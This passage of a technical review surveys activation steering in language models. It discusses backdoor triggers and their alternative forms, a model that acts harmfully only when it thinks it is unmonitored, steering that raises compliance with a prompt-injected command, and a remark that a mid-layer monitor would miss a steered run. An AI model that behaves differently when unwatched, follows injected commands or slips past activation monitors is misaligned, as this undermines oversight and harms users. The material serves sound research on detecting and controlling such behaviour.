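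A model can also learn to respond to a situation instead of a fixed phrase. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* used a model trained to choose a harmful action only when the prompt implied that nobody was monitoring it. The paper optimized vectors at layer 10, each to change the model's answer to one harmless prompt. Adding the best vector made the model choose the harmful action on 93.4 per cent of prompts where it normally chose the benign one. Subtracting it made the model choose the benign action on 83.4 per cent of prompts where it normally chose the harmful one.

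The model's creators had earlier built a vector from contrasts between prompts on which the model behaved well. Both adding and subtracting that vector made the model choose the harmful action, so it didn't work as a switch. The optimised vector did work as a switch, though results varied with the training prompt and the model had only two actions to choose from. Training for a large effect may also have exaggerated that effect, as with the directions that Tanyel and Ayvaz studied.

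### Other inputs that set off the same backdoor

A backdoor doesn't always need its exact trigger phrase. Gaperon's three-word French trigger works 98.9 per cent of the time in its original order. Kulumba and colleagues tested the five other orders and found that four worked at least 96 per cent of the time, while the full reversal worked 69.8 per cent of the time. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that each order almost surely gives a different last-position vector, so the switch doesn't require the original triggered state.

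Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries cut the share of prompts on which the model favoured French for the next token from 98 per cent, with the intact trigger, to 12 per cent. Kulumba and colleagues infer that early attention heads assemble each word from its tokens and then add the words' contributions at the last position. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, which would explain why the trigger still works when whole words are reordered but usually fails when tokens are shuffled between words.

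*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that trigger words different from those used in training also set off backdoors in language models. It also reports that adding a trigger to a harmful request moves the request's activations towards those of harmless requests. In that case, the general position of the activations does change with the behaviour.

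Researchers have deliberately searched for such alternative triggers in image classifiers. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, subtracted the average activation of clean images from that of triggered ones, then looked for small pixel changes that moved an image along this direction and produced the target label. These alternative triggers worked more than 90 per cent of the time, even after defences had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance. A standard attack that ignored the direction did about as well and often moved the activations the same way. Karayalçin et al. (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, also find that a single residual-stream direction controls the backdoor in each image model they tested. But pixels can change by tiny amounts, so these searches are more like searching for a soft suffix than for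 real tokens.

### Whole-state similarity or a specific direction

Projection onto a direction tracks the switch in behaviour better than whole-state similarity does, provided that an intervention has shown that the direction controls the behaviour. Detecting the trigger isn't enough, as the attention component with a perfect F1 score shows. A direction that normally accompanies the behaviour isn't enough either, since Gaperon's French probes missed the French trigger.

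Comparing whole states can still be useful if the comparison first removes what the model does on ordinary prompts. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a second model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They measured how far the two models' activations diverged on other prompts by summing the cosine differences at the last token across layers. The second model had never learned the backdoor, so the activations should diverge more on prompts that trigger it.

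One of their backdoors makes the model answer obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter with a quotation from the villain. Prompts that triggered it scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while near misses, which the model had learned to answer normally, scored 3.7. Another backdoor is triggered only if the user both claims to work with the federal government and asks for a position on policy. Its triggers scored 7.0 and its near misses 3.7. Triggers scored higher than near misses in both cases, but for the second backdoor the near misses scored more than half as high as the triggers.

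## How the layer and the token positions change the result

The layer and token positions of a match affect how much of the behaviour it reproduces. In steering experiments, moving the vector to another layer can weaken or even reverse its effect, and the best layer differs from one prompt to the next. There is less evidence about matching itself, because Akar's searches used a fixed set of four layers for each model.

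### What steering leaves unchanged

Suppose a researcher adds a German steering vector after layer 15, at the template tokens. While the model reads the prompt, the states after layers 1 to 14 are the same as they would be for the English question without the vector. A text input can't change the state after layer 15 while leaving those earlier states unchanged, because it affects layer 15 only through the layers below it.

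The residual stream is a running sum, so we can write this difference down. Let $e_i$ be the token's own vector at position $i$, and let $c_i^{(k)}$ be what layer $k$ adds there. Then

$$h_i^{(15)} = e_i + \sum_{k=1}^{15} c_i^{(k)}.$$

To match the steered state, a text has to satisfy

$$\Delta e_i + \sum_{k=1}^{15} \Delta c_i^{(k)} = \alpha v,$$

where $\Delta$ stands for the change from the plain question. Steering adds $\alpha v$ in one step and leaves every term on the left at zero. With text, the layers have to build up the whole shift between them. At a template token, $\Delta e_i$ is zero even for text, because the token itself is the same. The shift there can start only when attention reads the suffix.

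If the researcher adds the vector straight after the token lookup, before layer 1, no suffix can bring the template tokens any closer to the target than the plain question does. Adding the vector at a higher layer gives the suffix more layers in which to build the shift, but more of the computation then differs from the steered run. A monitor that reads the template tokens at layer 8 would find nothing unusual in a run steered at layer 15, but it might detect a suffix that produces the same state at layer 15. Once the steered model has begun its reply in German, its lower-layer activations also differ from those in the unsteered run, because those layers are processing German words.

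### Early and late matches

Exact matches are better at earlier layers. If activations match exactly at every position after layer 10, they also match at all later layers, as long as nobody adds another vector there. An exact match after layer 22 doesn't imply one at layer 10.

When activations nearly match, later layers can shrink or enlarge the remaining difference. Suppose each layer multiplies the length of that difference by the same factor. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, so a factor of 1.05 would more than double a difference left after layer 10, but would enlarge one left after layer 22 by only 22 per cent. A factor of 0.95 would shrink them to 44 and 81 per cent of their original length. In real models the factor depends on the direction of the difference, so the outcome is hard to predict, especially when the match is made at an early layer.

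Matching activations at a late layer puts the match closer to the output but leaves fewer layers to process it. Having fewer layers left matters most after the first word of the reply, because the match extends to the attention cache only in the layers above it. The table shows this for the four layers Akar used in Gemma-2-2B and for the top layer.

| Match at the template tokens after layer | Layers in which text can build the shift | Layers whose stored keys and values the match covers |
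|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 16 |
| 14 | 14 | 12 |
| 18 | 18 | 8 |
| 22 | 22 | 4 |
| 26 (top) | 26 | 0 |

Matching the activations after the top layer could produce "Hier" as the first word, but it could affect the rest of the reply only through that word.

Measured closeness also varies with the layer, as *Steer Like the LLM* found when it compared steering with written instructions. It took replies that Llama-3.2-3B had written under an instruction to be sycophantic. It then ran the same replies through the model with the instruction, with steering, and with neither. If $\Delta_{\text{prompt}}$ is the change in activations caused by the instruction and $\Delta_{\text{steer}}$ the change caused by steering, the error is

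$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_{\text{prompt}} - \Delta_{\text{steer}} \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{prompt}} \rVert}.$$

The error is the relative distance defined earlier, with the instructed state as the target, so an unsteered model scores 1. For methods that steered only layer 16, the error rose above 1 at that layer, which means the steered activations were further from the instructed state than unsteered ones. The error fell below 1 in later layers, so the steered activations were closer there. The paper attributes this to later layers partly returning the activations to their usual pattern.

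Different instructions that ask for the same trait can produce quite different activations. From layer 10 upwards, the model's states under such instructions differed more from one another than the states produced by the best all-layer steering method differed from those produced by an instruction. That method had an advantage, because its training minimised this kind of distance. Still, because instructions vary this much, a poor match with one of them is weak evidence that a text won't produce the trait.

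### A toy model in which the wrong layer reverses the effect

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, construct a small model in which the right injection layer depends on the input. It has four possible inputs and two numbers per vector. The second layer keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If the vector after layer 2 is $(a, b)$, their score for the desired behaviour simplifies to

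$$u = 2a + f(b) - 1, \qquad f(b) = \begin{cases} -0.75\,b & 0 \le b \le 4 \\ -3 & 4 \le b \le 12 \\ -3 + 0.75\,(b - 12) & b \ge 12. \end{cases}$$

Increasing $a$ always raises the score. Increasing $b$ lowers it at first, makes no difference in the middle range, and raises it above 12.

Two of the four inputs are positive examples with equal weight, and their layer-1 vectors are $(1, -32)$ and $(1, 16)$. The other two are negative examples, with layer-1 vectors $(0, -8)$, weighted three quarters, and $(0, 16)$, weighted one quarter. At layer 1, the positive examples average $(1, -8)$ and the negative ones $(0, -2)$, so the difference-of-means vector is $(1, -6)$. At layer 2, after negative numbers are set to zero, the averages are $(1, 8)$ and $(0, 4)$, so the vector is $(1, 4)$. The same examples therefore give a vector that lowers the second number at layer 1 and one that raises it at layer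 2.

Without steering, the third input's $(0, -8)$ becomes $(0, 0)$ at layer 2, which scores −1. Steering at layer 1 gives $(1, -14)$, which becomes $(1, 0)$ and raises the score to 1, while steering at layer 2 gives $(1, 4)$ and lowers the score to $2 - 3 - 1 = -2$. The effects are reversed for the fourth input. Steering at layer 1 turns $(0, 16)$ into $(1, 10)$ and lowers the score from −1 to −2, while steering at layer 2 gives $(1, 20)$ and raises it to 4.

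| Layer-1 vector | Score without steering | Steered at layer 1 | Steered at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −32) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 16) | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| (0, −8) | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| (0, 16) | −1 | −2 | 4 |

For every input, steering at one layer raises the score and steering at the other lowers it. Steering at layer 1 lowers the score for the fourth input, so a text that exactly reproduced the resulting state would lower it too.

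A later layer can also erase a mismatch at an earlier one. In this model, the layer-1 vectors $(1, -14)$ and $(1, -1)$ are 13 apart, but both become $(1, 0)$ at layer 2 and get the same score.

Gadgil and colleagues designed the example to prove that such cases can exist. It has no attention and no residual stream, and they chose the scoring function for the purpose. They note that if the score rose linearly with the model's outputs, layer 2 would be the best choice for every input.

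### How much the best layer varies in real models

Gadgil and colleagues then tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 13 sets of 1,000 two-choice questions. Eight sets concern a model's personality and views, and five concern behaviours linked to catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The researchers added difference-of-means vectors at the last token, at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength, they subtracted the log-probability of the other answer from that of the answer that shows the behaviour. They define *steerability* as the slope of this difference against strength. A positive slope means the vector pushes in the intended direction.

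Choosing the best layer for each question, instead of one layer for the whole set, raised average steerability by 55 per cent in the Llama model and 86 per cent in the Qwen model. On average, the best layer was 3.8 layers from the fixed one in Llama, which has 32 layers, and 6.5 layers from it in Qwen, which has 40.

Those gains are an upper limit, because they come from trying all 32 layers on each question and keeping the best, which can never do worse than a fixed layer. In a stronger test, a small network predicted the best layer from the text of questions it had not been trained on. Using the predicted layer raised average steerability from 1.26 to 1.50 in Llama (19 per cent) and from 1.49 to 1.68 in Qwen (12 per cent). The share of questions that moved in the intended direction rose from 75 to 85 per cent in Llama, but only from 83 to 85 per cent in Qwen. Some of the variation between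 questions is therefore predictable from the prompt.

In a few cases, using the fixed layer had the opposite of the intended effect on average. One was narcissism in the Qwen model, when the system message already described the model as having that trait. Using the predicted layers instead made the average effect positive.

These experiments don't separate the effect of the layer from the effect of the vector, because each layer has its own difference-of-means vector. A failure at layer 10 could mean that layer 10 is a bad place to intervene or that its vector is poor. The same problem would affect a search for a text with matching activations, because the vector also defines the target.

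### One vector, two behaviours and 32 layers

The useful layers can also depend on the behaviour measured. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on invented documents about characters with two traits each. One character, Ducky, explains science in the manner of a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After this training alone, the model showed almost no sign of either trait.

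Hahm and colleagues built a steering vector for the first trait of each of three characters and added it at each of the 32 layers in turn, at several strengths. At the best settings, all the replies to one set of questions showed the first trait. They used a second set of questions to test for the second trait, which they had not steered towards. Steering towards the rubber-duck style made the model discourage friendships in up to 70 per cent of replies. For the other two characters, the second trait appeared in up to 60 and 90 per cent of replies. The second traits appeared only within limited ranges of layers and strengths, and never in a version of the model that hadn't been trained on the documents.

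Overlap between the two traits' vectors could have explained this. To test that, Hahm and colleagues removed from the first trait's vector $v$ its component along the second trait's vector $u$:

$$\tilde{v} = v - \frac{v \cdot u}{\lVert u \rVert^2}\, u.$$

The second trait still reached 60 to 80 per cent, though at different layers and strengths. The new vector has no projection on the second trait's direction at the injection layer, so a probe along that direction would show no change there. The second trait appeared anyway, presumably because later layers connected the two traits.

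The exact percentages are uncertain because each setting produced only ten replies and the reported figures are the highest from many settings. If the true rate were 50 per cent at all 32 layers and the results varied independently, the best layer would still show 80 per cent or more about five times in six. The contrast with the version that never showed the second trait is much more reliable than any ranking of layers.

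### Steering at one layer and reading at another

A July 2026 project from a research training programme separated three steps that matching experiments often combine: changing the activations, reading them, and observing the behaviour. The task for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, was to summarise a web page containing a planted command. A line before the command falsely labelled it as coming from either the user or a software tool. Models are meant to follow users' instructions but not commands in a tool's output.

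The steering vector was the average difference in activations between the two labels, measured at the command's own tokens. The project added it at layer 11 and used a probe at layer 14 to read whether the model represented the command as the user's. Adding a vector less than half as long as a typical residual-stream vector raised the probe's reading nearly to its maximum. This is unsurprising with only three layers between the addition and the probe, and it doesn't show that what the probe measures affects behaviour.

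The third measurement was whether the model carried out the command. When the command had the tool label, compliance rose from almost zero to nearly 80 per cent as the steering strength increased, with 50 runs at each strength. When the command had the user label, subtracting the vector reduced compliance almost to zero. Random control vectors had less effect. An earlier attempt to steer along a probe's own direction had produced no statistically significant change in compliance, which again shows that a direction useful for reading a property can be poor for controlling it.

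The result is evidence that the activations at the command's tokens help cause the behaviour, in one model and one kind of task. Those tokens are in the middle of the prompt, and attention carries information from them to later tokens. A suffix comes after the command, so it can't change the activations there and would have to produce the same behaviour through the activations at later tokens.

### One layer or all of them

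Steering at every layer often works better than steering at one. *Steer Like the LLM* trained vectors to reproduce the activation changes that written instructions cause, and tested them on three traits: evil, sycophancy and making things up. It adjusted the steering strength until the replies were as coherent as those from a written instruction, then had a language model score the trait in the replies out of 100.

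| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, same strength at every token | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| One layer, strength set for each token | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| All layers, same strength at every token | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| All layers, strength set for each token | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Written instruction | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

An ordinary difference-of-means vector at one layer scored only 29 to 35. The all-layer versions have many more trained parameters than the one-layer versions, which may account for part of their advantage. Other work from July 2026 also found that intervening across all layers and positions was more effective than intervening at a single point.

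Steering at more layers doesn't always help. Gadgil and colleagues found that difference-of-means vectors worked better on the two-choice questions when they steered at the two layers their network ranked highest instead of just one. But a method that computes a new vector for each input still worked better at a single layer.

The layer that suits one-layer steering may be the one by which a written instruction has had most of its effect. *Steer Like the LLM* measured how much each layer contributes to an instruction's effect. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer that earlier research had selected for steering was either the last layer with a large contribution or the one just after it. The accumulated effect levelled off at about the same point. For replies in German, the paper used layer 16 of Gemma-2-2B, the best layer for an earlier steering method. Layer 16 is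 between two of the layers that Akar matched, 14 and 18.

None of these experiments varies the matched layer while keeping the quality of the match the same. Akar chose four layers per model, favouring middle and later ones, and doesn't claim they are the best. The thesis plots the distance to the target for each layer, but each suffix had to match all four, so a suffix's success can't be credited to any one layer. To isolate the effect of the layer, a researcher could search against one layer at a time, stop every search at the same relative distance, and compare each layer's rate of German replies with the target rate for that layer. Even then, equal relative distances at two layers might not be equally good matches, because the remaining mismatch may affect later layers differently.

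### The last token or all the template tokens

Akar gives two practical reasons for using several template tokens: they stay the same from run to run, while the words of a reply change, and together they carry a stronger steering signal than one token does.

One comparison on Gemma-2-2B tests the second argument. With the cosine loss, suffixes that matched only the last prompt token produced German for 12 of 30 questions (40 per cent). Matching at all the template tokens raised this to 16 (53.3 per cent). A difference of four questions is weak evidence, as in the comparison with the phrase search on Qwen3-1.7B. In the refusal searches, matching at all the template tokens also increased full compliance, from one request to five.

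Using more token positions makes the match more specific, since a text that matches one token's vector by accident is less likely to match five. It also covers more of the cache that the model can use when generating the reply's later words. The squared-distance loss at the same template tokens reached 86.7 per cent, so in this experiment the choice of loss mattered more than the choice of positions.

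A vector can act at a different token position from the one where a researcher reads it. Akar read the German vector near the end of a finished answer but added it at the template tokens, before the answer began. The refusal vector came from the last prompt token in Gemma and Llama, but from the fifth-last in Qwen3, whose template ends with an empty reasoning block. "The last token" can refer to quite different points in the prompt across models.

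### A prefix can reach the question, but matching it didn't help

A *prefix* is a string placed before the question. Unlike a suffix, it can change the activations at the question's tokens, because those tokens come later and can attend to it. A search for a prefix can therefore include those activations in its target.

Akar compared two targets on Gemma-2-2B, one in which the steering vector acts only at the template tokens and one in which it also acts at the question's tokens.

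| Target for the prefix search | Strength 1.0 | Strength 2.0 | Strength 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template tokens only | 16.7% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Question and template tokens | 23.3% | 33.3% | 30.0% |

The wider target did slightly better than the template tokens at the lowest strength, by two questions out of 30, but worse by eight questions at strength 2.0 and by eleven at 3.0. The 95 per cent Wilson intervals at 3.0 do not overlap (49 to 81 per cent for the template tokens and 17 to 48 per cent for the wider target), so the gap at that strength is unlikely to be due to the choice of questions.

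The wider target may be too hard to match. For a 20-token question, it has 100 vectors across the four layers instead of 20, and 80 of them belong to the question. A search with the same number of free tokens could lower its total loss by improving the match on the question tokens while matching poorly on the template tokens, which come just before the reply.

The target could also be the cause. Adding the vector at 25 positions has a stronger overall effect than adding it at five, so a strength that works well at the template tokens may be too high for the whole prompt. This would fit the wider target's small advantage at 1.0 and its lack of improvement from 2.0 to 3.0. Akar doesn't give a target rate for the wider target, and having one would help distinguish the two explanations. If steering all 25 positions directly produced fluent German, the search would be the more likely cause.

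The best prefixes did worse than suffixes, which reached 86.7 per cent at a strength of 2.0. This may be partly because a suffix sits right next to the template tokens, and partly because a prefix also changes how the model processes the question.

### Prompts affect some tokens far more than others

Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every chosen token, but *Steer Like the LLM* reports that written instructions change activations by different amounts at different tokens. In sycophantic replies, the change was close to zero at some tokens and tended to be large at the punctuation between sentences and at points where the reply could turn either towards or away from flattery. In some layers, the instruction added almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question.

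To imitate this, the paper let the strength depend on the activation already at each token:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha\,\lambda(h_i)\,v, \qquad \lambda(h_i) = \max(0,\; w \cdot h_i + b).$$

Training sets the direction $w$, the number $b$ and the vector $v$. A token receives no push when $w \cdot h_i + b$ is negative. Varying the push by token in this way raised the trait score by 9 to 25 points across the three models when only one layer was steered. It made little difference when all layers were steered, perhaps because later layers can redistribute a uniform push to the tokens where it matters.

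On some formatting instructions, training one vector per layer barely reduced the distance from the prompted state, and vectors trained to make the desired reply more likely usually worked better than vectors trained to match activations.

A suffix, like an instruction, stays in the cache throughout the reply, but Akar's search tested its effect only at the template tokens. Two suffixes with the same loss could therefore have different effects at a later sentence break, where the model might continue in German with one and return to English with the other.
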